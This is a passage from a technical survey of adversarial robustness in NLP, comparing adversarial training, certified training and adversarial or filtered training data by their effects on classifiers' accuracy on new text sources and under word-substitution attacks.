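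Attacks that search anew against each model avoid this problem, because the altered text did not exist when the model was trained. Improvement is least regular under attacks of this kind, which Yoo and Qi used, as did Howe and colleagues. RoBERTa's rank depends on the attack, and size helps on IMDb but not on the word-length task. The steadiest gains appear on fixed, public collections such as AdvGLUE. This contrast does not prove that exposure inflated the scores, because the two groups of studies also used different models and attacks. Even so, it makes a rising AdvGLUE score poor evidence that a newer model would withstand an attacker who can search for that model's weaknesses.

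## What adversarial training does to accuracy on new kinds of text

Adversarial training has only a small effect on a pretrained classifier's accuracy on text from a new source. In most experiments, this accuracy changed by less than two points, usually for the better, even when an attack's success rate fell by more than half. The larger changes were losses, and most came from training examples whose edits had probably changed the correct label.

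### Edited sentences and perturbed vectors

The most direct way to do adversarial training is to attack the classifier during training and add the edited texts to the training set under their original labels. Yoo and Qi train a model with parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, A(\theta,x,y), y)\big].$$

Here $L$ is the loss on a text $x$ with label $y$, $A(\theta,x,y)$ is the edited text, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the edited texts (1 in their experiments). Both terms use the same label $y$, so the method assumes that the edits don't change the correct label.

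This kind of training is slow, because a word-substitution attack may run the model thousands of times to edit one text. Many attacks also load a second network to check that the edited text keeps its meaning. TextFooler took 4.8 hours to attack 1,000 IMDb reviews.

The alternative is to leave the words alone and perturb their vectors. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, start from the objective

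$$\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(X+\delta), y)\Big],$$

where $X$ holds the word vectors of a text and $\delta$ is a perturbation of at most size $\epsilon$. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. One forward and one backward pass through the network yield this direction for every word at once, with no list of synonyms and no check on meaning.

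The perturbed vectors usually don't match any real sentence. Zhu and colleagues accept this because they want the effect of the training, not the examples themselves. They add that nobody knows how to build label-preserving word edits reliably without human judges. They also call their adversary strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can make changes that no wording can produce. But that is true only if $\epsilon$ is large enough to reach the vectors of real substitute words.

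Two related methods allow changes far too small to reach the words TextFooler would substitute. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) and *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) let each number in a vector change by at most 0.00001. A word vector in BERT Base has 768 numbers, so it can move by about 0.0003 in total. Two vectors of length 1 that just pass TextFooler's similarity check are 0.77 apart, more than 2,000 times as far. The two sets of vectors have different scales, but the difference is not enough to close that gap.

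The methods also differ in how they use the perturbation. FreeLB takes several gradient steps for each batch of texts and trains on the perturbed vectors from every step. The extra training signal is almost free, since the passes that compute $\delta$ also show how to adjust the model's parameters. SMART drops the label from the adversarial term and penalises any change in the model's output:

$$L(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), f_\theta(x)\big).$$

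Here $\ell$ measures how much two outputs differ, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. SMART also discourages large changes in the model's outputs from one training update to the next.

Liu and colleagues' method, ALUM, applies the same penalty during pretraining as well. They found that it worked better than training against the label, especially where labels are unreliable, as in pretraining, where several words often fit a blank but only one counts as correct. They ran half a million ordinary steps and then half a million adversarial ones. Together these took about as long as 1.6 million ordinary steps, so each adversarial step took a little over twice as long as an ordinary one.

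### Training on edited text

Yoo and Qi's procedure, A2T ("Attacking to Training"), begins with one epoch, a full pass through the training data, on unaltered text. Three adversarial epochs follow. Before each one, the program shuffles the data and attacks one text at a time until successful attacks have produced edited texts equal to 20% of the training set. The model then trains on the original and edited texts together.

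The attack saves time by using the gradient to rank words, which takes one forward and backward pass instead of one run of the model per word. It uses DistilBERT to check that its changes preserve meaning, which needs a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's sentence encoder. Attacking 1,000 IMDb reviews took 1.7 hours.

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on 20,000 IMDb reviews, 8,500 short film reviews from MR, 30,000 Yelp reviews and 550,000 SNLI pairs, with three random seeds per model. They repeated the experiment with A2T-MLM, the version that takes its replacement words from BERT. The next table shows, in per cent, accuracy on the new source after each kind of training, then TextFooler's success rate before and after A2T training.

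| Training source → new source | Model | Ordinary | A2T | A2T-MLM | TextFooler success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb → Yelp | BERT | 92.13 | 92.50 | 90.67 | 85.0 → 66.0 |
| | RoBERTa | 94.09 | 94.41 | 94.48 | 95.2 → 82.4 |
| MR → Yelp | BERT | 90.60 | 88.45 | 85.32 | 91.6 → 90.6 |
| | RoBERTa | 93.42 | 93.45 | 92.93 | 94.4 → 91.0 |
| Yelp → IMDb | BERT | 88.31 | 89.24 | 85.01 | 55.9 → 57.9 |
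| | RoBERTa | 91.94 | 91.86 | 90.44 | 74.5 → 68.7 |
| SNLI → MultiNLI | BERT | 73.34 | 73.79 | 70.93 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| | RoBERTa | 77.66 | 77.88 | 74.82 | 96.7 → 91.4 |

A2T raised out-of-domain accuracy in six of the eight cases, always by less than one point. The 2.15-point loss for BERT on MR cancels these gains, and the average change over the eight cases is 0.01 points.

Most of the gains on sentiment also reflect better general accuracy. A2T raised in-domain accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points in all six sentiment cases. If accuracy follows a trend line with a slope of 1 on the logit scale, BERT's rise from 96.34% to 96.68% on Yelp predicts 89.3% on IMDb. BERT scored 89.24%. Accuracy on the new source did not exceed what the in-domain score predicts in any of the six cases.

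A2T did best on SNLI. In-domain accuracy fell by 0.1 points for BERT and 0.4 for RoBERTa while accuracy on MultiNLI rose, leaving BERT 0.7 points and RoBERTa 1.1 points above the same trend line. These effects are small, and the published table doesn't include the spread across the three seeds. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, scores varied between seeds by about 0.3 points on SST-2 and by more than a point on smaller tasks.

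The loss on MR may be due more to the data than to the adversary. Yoo and Qi also tried two ordinary ways of generating extra training text, one of which translates each review into German and back. Both lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.1 points when it was trained on MR and tested on Yelp. MR is the smallest of the four training sets, and its single sentences give a model little context, so altered copies may easily mislead it.

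A2T-MLM did worse than ordinary training in seven of the eight cases, by 2.1 points on average. BERT had the largest drops, 5.3 points when trained on MR and tested on Yelp, and 3.3 points when trained on Yelp and tested on IMDb.

Adversarial training changed the attack results much more, but unevenly. The A2T attack's success rate against BERT fell from 42.9% to 12.7% on IMDb and from 53.3% to 15.6% on SNLI. The gain was smaller against TextFooler, which the models had not trained on. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from about 14% to 32% on IMDb but fell from about 42% to 41% on Yelp, although its accuracy on new text rose more there than anywhere else.

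Adversarially trained models look much more robust when tested on old adversarial examples than when attacked again. After A2T training, BERT correctly labelled 94.0% of the IMDb reviews that TextFooler had used to fool the ordinary BERT, but new TextFooler attacks on the trained model still succeeded 66.0% of the time. Much of that 94.0% doesn't depend on adversarial training, since in Jin and colleagues' experiments an ordinary BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the reviews that had fooled a convolutional network.

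### Training on perturbed vectors

The vector methods gave slightly larger and more consistent gains on new text than A2T, though almost all the evidence comes from MultiNLI. The table shows BERT Base's accuracy (%) before and after each method on the five training genres (matched) and the five other genres (mismatched).

| Method | Matched genres | Mismatched genres |
|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 84.6 → 85.7 | 83.4 → 84.6 |
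| SMART | 84.5 → 85.6 | 84.4 → 86.0 |
| ALUM | 84.5 → 85.8 | 84.4 → 86.1 |

Accuracy on the new genres rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points, about as much as in Yi and colleagues' tests on letters and face-to-face speech. But accuracy on the familiar genres also rose, by 1.1 to 1.3 points. Relative to the trend line used above, FreeLB adds no accuracy on the new genres, and SMART and ALUM add 0.4 to 0.5 points.

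Jiang and colleagues conclude that SMART reduces the effect of domain shift, because a model trained with it does better on MultiNLI's new genres than on the familiar ones. Their results on the separate GLUE test set, where RoBERTa with SMART scored 91.0% on familiar genres and 90.8% on new ones, weaken that conclusion. Ordinary BERT is already almost as accurate on the new genres as on the familiar ones, so any method has little loss to reduce on MultiNLI.

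Some of the improvement does not come from the perturbations. When Jiang and colleagues removed the adversarial penalty from SMART but kept the limit on sudden updates, accuracy on familiar genres fell from 85.6% to 84.8%, still above ordinary BERT's 84.5%. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of training time by pretraining ordinary BERT for as long as ALUM. It scored 85.0% on familiar genres and 84.8% on new ones, which reduces ALUM's advantage on new genres from 1.7 points to 1.3.

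Liu and colleagues also tested ALUM on biomedical text, which is very different from the Wikipedia articles used in pretraining. The models had to find the names of things such as genes and diseases, and scores rose by 0.8 to 2.3 points on three datasets. But the researchers first fine-tuned each model on labelled biomedical examples, so the test shows how well pretraining prepares a model for a new field, not how well a finished classifier handles text from an unfamiliar source.

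### The vector methods on adversarial tests

SMART raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on Adversarial NLI from 53.7% to 57.1%. People wrote this dataset's examples in three rounds to fool earlier models. Accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.4% on the first round but rose from 44.4% to 50.3% on the third.

Results are less encouraging on AdvGLUE, the fixed collection of adversarial examples for five tasks. Wang and colleagues tested SMART, FreeLB and *InfoBERT* (2020), a training method based on information theory. The next table gives average scores. The last column, calculated from the scores on each task, leaves out RTE, an inference dataset with only 304 of the 4,978 test examples.

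| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE without RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 91.44 | 50.21 | 51.4 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 | 49.5 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 | 47.6 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 | 47.7 |
| BERT, ordinary | 85.76 | 33.68 | 32.0 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 | 28.3 |

SMART's 3.5-point gain for RoBERTa comes entirely from RTE, where accuracy rose from 45.4% with ordinary training, which is worse than guessing, to 70.4%. SMART lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 50.9% on the sentiment examples and from 50.8% to 45.6% on the MultiNLI examples from similar genres. Without RTE, all three methods leave RoBERTa less accurate than ordinary training does, although Wang and colleagues conclude that SMART and FreeLB are particularly helpful for it.

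SMART also lowered BERT's scores on four of the five tasks. InfoBERT lost four points even though Wang and colleagues tried several settings and reported the best result.

The methods raised accuracy on some test sets and lowered it on others. With SMART, RoBERTa's accuracy on TextFooler's examples rose from 56.5% to 62.9%, but its accuracy on examples with distracting additions fell from 41.9% to 40.1%. With FreeLB, accuracy on TextFooler's examples fell to 52.0%, while accuracy on sentences built from hand-made templates, which test negation and the order of events, rose from 37.8% to 66.9%.

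Zhu and colleagues showed that FreeLB makes RoBERTa's loss less sensitive to small perturbations of its word vectors. They searched near each text for the perturbation that raised the loss most. On RTE, the median rise was 0.00051 after ordinary training and 0.00030 after FreeLB, and FreeLB also gave the smallest rise on two other tasks. This lower sensitivity did not protect the model against TextFooler's word swaps in AdvGLUE.

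### What a guarantee costs

Certified training is meant to make it possible to prove that no permitted word swap can change a classifier's label. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) uses interval bound propagation, a method from work on images. For each word, the program finds the lowest and highest value that each number in the word's vector could take if an attacker swapped in any permitted synonym. It then calculates the limits on each layer's output from the limits on the layer before it, up to the loss.

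Suppose a classifier computes $2a - b$ and answers "positive" whenever the result is above zero. If the permitted synonyms keep $a$ between 0.2 and 0.5 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, the result lies between 0.1 and 0.9. No combination of swaps can therefore change the label, and there is no need to test each one. Training the model to minimise the upper limit of its loss over these swaps pushes it towards answers that can be verified this way.

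The limits are loose because they allow every number to take its worst value at once, even when no synonym produces that combination. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), they get exponentially looser with depth, and the method gave no usable result on BERT. The approach therefore works mainly on small networks. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied it to character and synonym swaps and reported ordinary test accuracy comparable to that of uncertified models.

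*SAFER* avoids the problem of depth by treating the classifier as a black box. It classifies many copies of a text with randomly chosen synonyms and combines the results. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) notes that this works for any model. But in the causal-intervention paper's comparison, SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% as its settings became more protective. According to the paper, chains of synonyms connect words with unrelated meanings, so the random replacements blur distinctions the classifier needs.

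The same paper's method, CISS, achieved certified robustness of 90.6% on Yelp and 76.5% on IMDb, about seven points above the next best method on each. Certified robustness here is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof holds.

These accuracy losses were all measured on test text from the training source, so they do not show how much accuracy a certified model would lose on text from a new source. If a certified model followed the trend line with a slope of 1, a fall from 96% to 82% in-domain would go with a fall from 90% to about 63% on a harder source. This is a projection, and a model that relies less on individual words might do better. The proof does not guarantee accuracy on a new source, because it covers only replacing words in a given text with their listed synonyms.

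### Training against one attack and testing with others

The most recent evidence on how adversarial training carries over comes from text scoring, a task close to classification. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies retrievers and rerankers, which score how well a passage answers a search query, and reward models, which score a chatbot's replies. An attack succeeds if, for example, an edited but irrelevant passage gets the highest score.

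They trained models against typing errors and scrambled words, word swaps guided by the gradient, perturbed vectors, and inserted text. A combined version used all four. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the reranker, which has 0.6 billion parameters. "Contextual swaps" take replacement words from a masked language model, as A2T-MLM does. The last column is an average score out of 100 on ordinary search tests, which is higher when relevant passages rank nearer the top.

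| Training | Typing and word errors | Gradient-guided swaps | Contextual swaps | Inserted sentence | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 97.9 | 93.8 | 21.1 | 61.5 |
| Typing and word errors | 75.6 | 95.2 | 90.7 | 23.0 | 62.1 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2 | 88.3 | 91.4 | 21.8 | 61.5 |
| Perturbed vectors | 91.1 | 97.6 | 94.9 | 20.1 | 62.2 |
| Inserted text | 96.2 | 100 | 95.9 | 0.2 | 61.9 |
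| Combined | 80.8 | 94.5 | 92.4 | 0.3 | 62.4 |

Each defence worked best against the attack it was designed for. Training on inserted text almost eliminated errors from inserted sentences but made the reranker easier to fool with word swaps. Training on perturbed vectors, the approach behind FreeLB and ALUM, barely changed any of the attack success rates. Combining the defences protected against more kinds of attack than any single defence, though contextual swaps still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

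These rates are high partly because the attack was strong, with up to 512 rounds of edits allowed. The number of rounds an attack needs is more informative. Attacks using typing and word errors needed an average of 122 rounds against the ordinary reranker and 273 against the combined one.

A weaker attack would have made the defences look much better. When Tamber and colleagues limited the attack to 128 rounds and a narrower search, training against typing errors cut its success rate against a retriever from 72% to 9%. With the full search, the same training cut it only from 99.7% to 78.0%. Earlier results against quick attacks, including Yoo and Qi's, may overstate the protection for the same reason.

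The combined training also gave small gains on new sources. The retrievers and rerankers had trained on four collections of questions and claims. Seven of the twelve ordinary tests used material from elsewhere, such as financial questions and research on COVID-19. Combined training raised the reranker's average from 51.1 to 52.2 on those seven and from 76.1 to 76.8 on the five from familiar sources. It raised the average of the retriever, a BERT Base model, from 47.7 to 48.5 on the new sources. Most of that gain came from one collection of climate claims, and the retriever's scores fell on three of the seven tests.

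So robustness and performance on new text could improve together, but performance on new text rose by about one point, as in the older work on classifiers. Reward models did not improve consistently. Combined training lowered the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 63.3 to 62.9 and raised that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 66.9 to 67.8.

Using a larger model did not remove the need for adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, which had apparently had no adversarial training. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded against 86.3% of targets for the 1-billion-parameter model, 68.3% for the 3-billion model and 88.0% for the 8-billion model. The success rate of inserted sentences rose with model size, from 0.5% to 2.0%. Howe and colleagues found that size had a similarly irregular effect among spam classifiers.

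### Why the gains on new text are small

One explanation for the gains is regularization, meaning any constraint that stops a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training examples. Valid edits and tiny perturbations both teach a classifier to give nearby inputs the same answer, which should help most when training examples are scarce. Consistent with this, SMART raised BERT's accuracy by 7.7 points on RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, and by 0.1 points on SST-2, which has 67,000. Regularization would also raise in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy together, as happened on MultiNLI. It does not explain why A2T hurt BERT on MR, the smallest set that Yoo and Qi used.

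Wrong labels are a more likely cause of the losses. When an A2T-MLM replacement reverses the meaning of a review, the edited text still keeps its old label in training. Yoo and Qi blame such edits for the method's poor results. Their data support this explanation, because A2T-MLM lowered in-domain accuracy in all eight cases, and by the most on SNLI, where a single word often decides the label.

Bad labels could plausibly explain the size of the losses too. Edited texts make up one-sixth of the training data in each adversarial epoch, so wrong labels on them could affect at most about 17% of the data. Mishra and colleagues' RoBERTa lost six points on SST-2 when 30% of the training labels were wrong. But nobody checked the labels of Yoo and Qi's training edits, and A2T-MLM's edits differ from A2T's in fluency as well as in meaning. Relabeling a sample of the edits by hand would show how much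 of the loss comes from bad labels.

The small size of the perturbations may also limit the gains. Neither tiny changes to word vectors nor synonym swaps expose a model to a new subject, so they should have little effect on how much accuracy it loses on one. This also helps to explain why text classifiers avoid the large losses of accuracy seen in image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues cite losses of up to 10 and 15 points on unaltered images after adversarial training, and note that earlier studies of language models had found gains instead. Liu and colleagues suggest that perturbed vectors stay closer to realistic text than perturbed images do to realistic pictures, and that pretraining on unlabelled text helps, but they did not test either idea.

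Larger perturbations can help a model on a new source and still leave it weaker on the sources it trained on. When Tamber and colleagues quadrupled the limit on perturbation size in their vector training, the retriever's score on climate claims, a new source, rose from 33.4 to 35.8. On Natural Questions, which was in its training data, it scored 42.5, compared with 51.6 after ordinary training.

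## What training on hard or filtered data does

Developers can also change the data before training, through adversarial data collection, filtering out easy examples, or adding text from other sources. In experiments from 2019 to 2023, hard examples usually raised scores on tests built in the same way, but did little for accuracy on ordinary text from new sources and sometimes lowered it. Adding sources helped most on new text but hardly changed accuracy on edited text.

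### Questions written to fool a model

The best-controlled evidence on adversarial data collection comes from question answering. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021), 741 crowd workers wrote questions about the first 100 words of 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They were randomly assigned to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT Large, another tried to fool ELECTRA Large, and the third had no model to fool. Workers with a target model earned a bonus for each question it got wrong. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups' questions come from the target model and the bonus, not from differences between the workers.

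With BERT as the target, the researchers then built three training sets of equal size, about 11,300 questions each. One had only questions that had fooled BERT, one had a random sample of everything the workers wrote while trying to fool it, and one had ordinary questions on the same passages. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set.

They tested the models on three adversarial datasets from earlier work and on 12 varied datasets, including news stories, film plots and biomedical articles. The table shows the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

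| Model | Test sets | Ordinary questions | Sample of adversarial questions | Only questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Adversarial | 17.7 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| BERT | Varied | 33.2 | 30.2 | 23.4 |
| RoBERTa | Adversarial | 24.3 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| RoBERTa | Varied | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 |
| ELECTRA | Adversarial | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| ELECTRA | Varied | 35.9 | 34.5 | 29.5 |

Training on questions that fooled BERT raised RoBERTa's score by 8.5 points on the adversarial sets and lowered it by 5.9 on the 12 varied datasets. One of those 12 was DROP, whose creators had also asked workers to fool a model. RoBERTa's score rose from 24.4 to 34.1 on DROP and fell by an average of 7.3 points on the other 11. Training on questions that fooled ELECTRA instead raised RoBERTa's score by 5.1 points on the adversarial sets and lowered it by 2.2 on the varied ones.

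Much of the damage came from keeping only the successful questions. Training on the random sample lowered RoBERTa's score by 1.3 points on the varied sets and gave it the same benefit on the adversarial ones. Successful questions cover less of the task, because workers stop asking questions the model can answer. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions each, 50 of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary ones. Bowman and Dahl had predicted this kind of gap for test sets, and here it appears in training data.

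Bad questions may also contribute, since a model is likely to get a confusing question wrong. "What is Lothal and its ancient location?" fooled BERT, but it asks for two things when the answer must be a single phrase. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about 20% of the questions, so the training sets may contain more questions like this.

Mixing the new questions with existing data did not always prevent the drop in performance. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the varied sets after training on 23,100 questions from an existing dataset, Natural Questions. Adding the questions that fooled BERT lowered the average to 42.2. The average was 47.0 when the random sample of adversarial questions was added instead, and 47.7 with ordinary questions.

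### Twenty rounds of collection

A single round of collection lets workers rely on whichever trick fools the current model. If developers retrain the model after every round, workers have to keep finding new tricks, and the examples may eventually cover the whole task. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested this with 20 rounds of data collection for natural language inference. To keep the work manageable, they used only ten passages, all from Project Gutenberg books, and two labels, entailed and not entailed.

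One group of workers wrote hypotheses without a model to fool. Another tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after each round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, and about 7,000 of them remained after other workers checked the labels. Researchers separately wrote 1,000 test hypotheses about the same passages, also without a model.

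Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the third group scored 84.4%, making 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies a score of about 79% for the latter. People scored 93.2%. The advantage carried over to a different model, ALBERT, which scored 83.1% after training on ordinary data and 85.8% after training on the third group's data.

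The adversarial hypotheses were longer and more varied, and they contained fewer shortcuts. A model given only the hypothesis, without the passage, predicted the correct label for 75.4% of the ordinary examples and 69.7% of those written against the updated model. But each adversarial example cost about twice as much.

These gains are for new hypotheses about passages seen in training, with about 700 training examples per passage. Wallace and colleagues found that all three final models did about as well on HANS and MultiNLI's new genres as the RoBERTa model they started from. Many rounds of adversarial collection therefore did not cause the loss that Kaushik and colleagues found, but they did not help on new sources either.

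That test could hardly have shown a large effect in either direction, because the starting model had already been trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER. SNLI and MultiNLI alone contain 943,000 examples, so another 7,000 examples about ten passages add less than 1%. Kaushik and colleagues, by contrast, trained some models only on the new questions. It is still unknown whether the drawback fades over many rounds for text from new sources.

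### Training on Adversarial NLI

Adversarial NLI provides a test with far more data, about 163,000 training examples across three rounds. Nie and colleagues added these examples to RoBERTa's training data, which already included SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER. The table shows accuracy in per cent on several inference tests. SNLI-Hard contains the SNLI test examples that a model cannot solve from the hypothesis alone. The last five rows are stress tests, each targeting one known difficulty.

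| Test | Without Adversarial NLI | With Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 54.0 | 73.8 |
| SNLI | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 90.5 | 90.6 |
| SNLI-Hard | 84.5 | 84.7 |
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1 | 80.6 |
| Antonyms | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Negation | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Word overlap | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| Spelling errors | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The large gains are on the adversarial test itself and on the tests of numerical reasoning and antonyms. The gain in numerical reasoning fits the training data, since 38% of the first-round examples that Nie and colleagues analysed involved numbers or quantities. They also describe Adversarial NLI as particularly useful for negation and word overlap, but RoBERTa's scores on those tests hardly moved. The improvement they saw on those tests is mostly relative to models from before BERT.

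They also replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI data with the same number of adversarial examples and concluded that adversarial data are more efficient. Scores on the adversarial test sets rose by 9.4 to 27.5 points. Scores on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by at most half a point, and some fell.

Training on Adversarial NLI alone is closer to a test of natural shift, because SNLI and MultiNLI are then new sources for the model. RoBERTa trained this way scored 83.5% on SNLI and 86.5% on MultiNLI's "mismatched" genres, where it did about as well as BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. These are good scores for 163,000 training examples. But Nie and colleagues did not compare them with the scores of a model trained on 163,000 ordinary examples from another source, so the result does not show whether writing the examples adversarially helped.

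In their paper on *Dynabench*, a platform for collecting adversarial data, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recommend training on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary examples. They cite earlier work on question answering in which training on adversarial data alone lowered scores on ordinary questions, while training on a mixture kept or slightly improved them. Mixing Adversarial NLI with ordinary data likewise kept or slightly improved RoBERTa's scores on ordinary examples, but BERT lost about a point on SNLI. Kaushik and colleagues' results suggest that the mixture should include workers' failed attempts to fool the model as well as their successful ones, as Adversarial NLI's training data do.

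### Filtering data and adding sources

Few experiments on training data have measured both kinds of robustness. *Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) measured both for four methods, using RoBERTa trained on SNLI for natural language inference and BERT trained on Natural Questions for question answering.

The "extra sources" method added MultiNLI for inference and five other datasets for question answering. Augmentation added copies of the training texts altered by, for example, swapping synonyms or deleting words. Debiasing kept the same data but changed the training to discourage known shortcuts. Filtering used AFLite, which removes the examples that simple classifiers find easy, on the theory that these contain the most shortcuts. Gokhale and colleagues kept the hardest 10%. For question answering, they adapted AFLite to keep questions whose answers a model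 could not guess from the passage alone.

The out-of-domain columns show average scores over ten parts of three challenge sets for inference, and over six datasets for question answering. The "edited" columns show scores on in-domain test texts that the researchers altered in six fixed ways, such as swapping letters or substituting synonyms. All scores are percentages.

| Training data | Inference: in-domain | Inference: out-of-domain | Inference: edited | Questions: in-domain | Questions: out-of-domain | Questions: edited |
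|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 89.6 | 61.74 | 79.65 | 63.76 | 32.91 | 59.54 |
| Extra sources | 87.8 | 63.30 | 80.00 | 65.07 | 42.69 | 60.98 |
| Augmentation | 87.2 | 63.14 | 79.97 | 63.84 | 32.35 | 60.50 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 | 63.37 | 80.07 | 64.58 | 34.34 | 60.58 |
| Filtering | 62.6 | 65.75 | 64.25 | 49.56 | 21.38 | 47.38 |

In natural language inference, filtering gave the best out-of-domain average and the worst accuracy on edited text. Both the gain and the loss are doubtful, so the apparent trade-off between the two kinds of robustness may not be real.

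The out-of-domain gain comes entirely from HANS, which supplies three of the ten scores. Those three rose by 18.1, 16.8 and 5.7 points, while the other seven together fell by half a point. Filtering therefore made RoBERTa less reliant on word overlap, the shortcut that HANS targets, but gave no general improvement. All ten tests are challenge sets, so the experiment does not test inference under natural shift.

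The fall on edited text mostly reflects lower accuracy in general. Accuracy fell by 15.4 points on edited inputs and by 27 points in-domain. Taken at face value, the filtered model did slightly better on edited text than on unaltered text, and on one mild kind of edit, based on CheckList, it scored 72.3%, almost ten points above its in-domain score. This is implausible, so the edited-text and in-domain figures probably come from different test texts or training runs.

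The CheckList edits offer a way around this problem because they barely affected the ordinary model, which scored 89.4% on them and 89.6% on unaltered text. If 72.3% is close to the filtered model's real in-domain accuracy, the six kinds of edit together reduced each model's accuracy by about 11% in relative terms. In that case, filtering made RoBERTa worse at the task but no more sensitive to edits.

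Attacking each model separately gives a similar result. Gokhale and colleagues counted the queries that the BAE attack needed to fool each natural language inference model. It needed an average of 53.6 queries after ordinary training and 51.1 after training on filtered data, about 5% fewer.

In question answering, filtering lowered all three scores by 11 to 14 points. Much of this drop may come from training on only a tenth of the data, but the researchers did not train a text model on a random tenth for comparison. They compared filtered and random samples only for images of handwritten digits, where a random sample gave better out-of-domain accuracy than a filtered one of the same size. Filtering also tends to keep mislabelled and ambiguous examples, as Phang and colleagues found when they filtered test sets.

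Adding training data from more sources produced the clearest gain in the study. In question answering, BERT's out-of-domain accuracy rose by 9.8 points, from 32.91% to 42.69%. Its accuracy on edited questions rose by 1.4 points, but in-domain accuracy rose by 1.3, so the gain on edited text is about what a slightly better model would show. The more varied data made BERT more robust to new kinds of text but not noticeably more robust to small edits, as one would expect if the two kinds of robustness are separate.

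Gokhale and colleagues reached a different conclusion, that out-of-domain accuracy and accuracy under attack are positively correlated, in line with Yi and colleagues' theory. They calculated the correlation on digit images, training on 10% to 100% of the data and measuring accuracy out of domain and under ten attacks. More data improved both. This does not show that a method that improves one will improve the other, and the experiment involved no text. In their natural language inference results, the method with the highest average out-of-domain accuracy had the lowest accuracy on edited text.

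### Training on several kinds of edit

Another approach is to fine-tune a finished classifier on a few hundred examples of each known weakness. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, tried this with a RoBERTa model that decides whether a statement follows from a table of facts. They edited statements by adding typing errors, negating them, changing numbers, changing locations or paraphrasing. Some edits change the correct label, such as replacing "over 5 years" with "over 10 years", and those training examples have the new label.

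They trained one model on 500 examples of each kind of edit and another on all five kinds together. The next table shows accuracy in per cent on unaltered statements about familiar kinds of table and about tables from new domains, and its average over the five edited test sets.

| Extra training | Familiar tables | New domains | Edited statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 | 62.3 | 61.7 |
| Typing errors | 75.3 | 63.3 | 60.3 |
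| Negation | 66.9 | 58.1 | 65.3 |
| Numbers | 62.1 | 52.5 | 64.6 |
| Locations | 55.8 | 49.7 | 65.1 |
| Paraphrase | 73.6 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| All five, mixed | 72.6 | 59.2 | 70.2 |

Training on a single kind of edit often helped with that kind and hurt elsewhere. Training on changed locations raised the model's score on location edits from 70.2% to 86.1% but lowered it by 12.7 points on new domains. A likely reason for the drop is that changing a place or number usually makes a true statement false, so the model may have learned to answer "contradiction" too often. Training on typing errors, which don't change the label, did not lower scores on the unaltered tests.

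The model trained on a mix of all five kinds of training data did best on edited text, scoring 8.5 points above the original model. It lost almost nothing on familiar tables but lost 3.1 points on new domains. This is one of the few experiments to measure robustness to both new kinds of text and adversarial attack in the same classifiers, and five of its six retrained models did worse on new domains.

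Prompts can improve a model's accuracy on edited text without changing its parameters. GPT-3.5 averaged 57.6% on edited statements with only a description of the task, 64.2% with a few worked examples of ordinary statements, and 67.1% with a description and examples of typing errors. Compared with the task description alone, the prompt about typing errors raised accuracy on all five kinds of edit and lowered it by only a point on unaltered statements. Describing one kind of error therefore seems to help with others, though each score comes from only 300 statements.

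### More natural adversarial examples

Part of the trouble with adversarial data may be that it is unlike ordinary writing, so more natural examples might make better training material. *NaturalAdversaries* (Gabriel, Palangi and Choi, 2022) generates such examples automatically for hate speech detection and inference. It finds the words that most influence a classifier's decision, then gives those words and the opposite label to GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI, which writes a new text around them.

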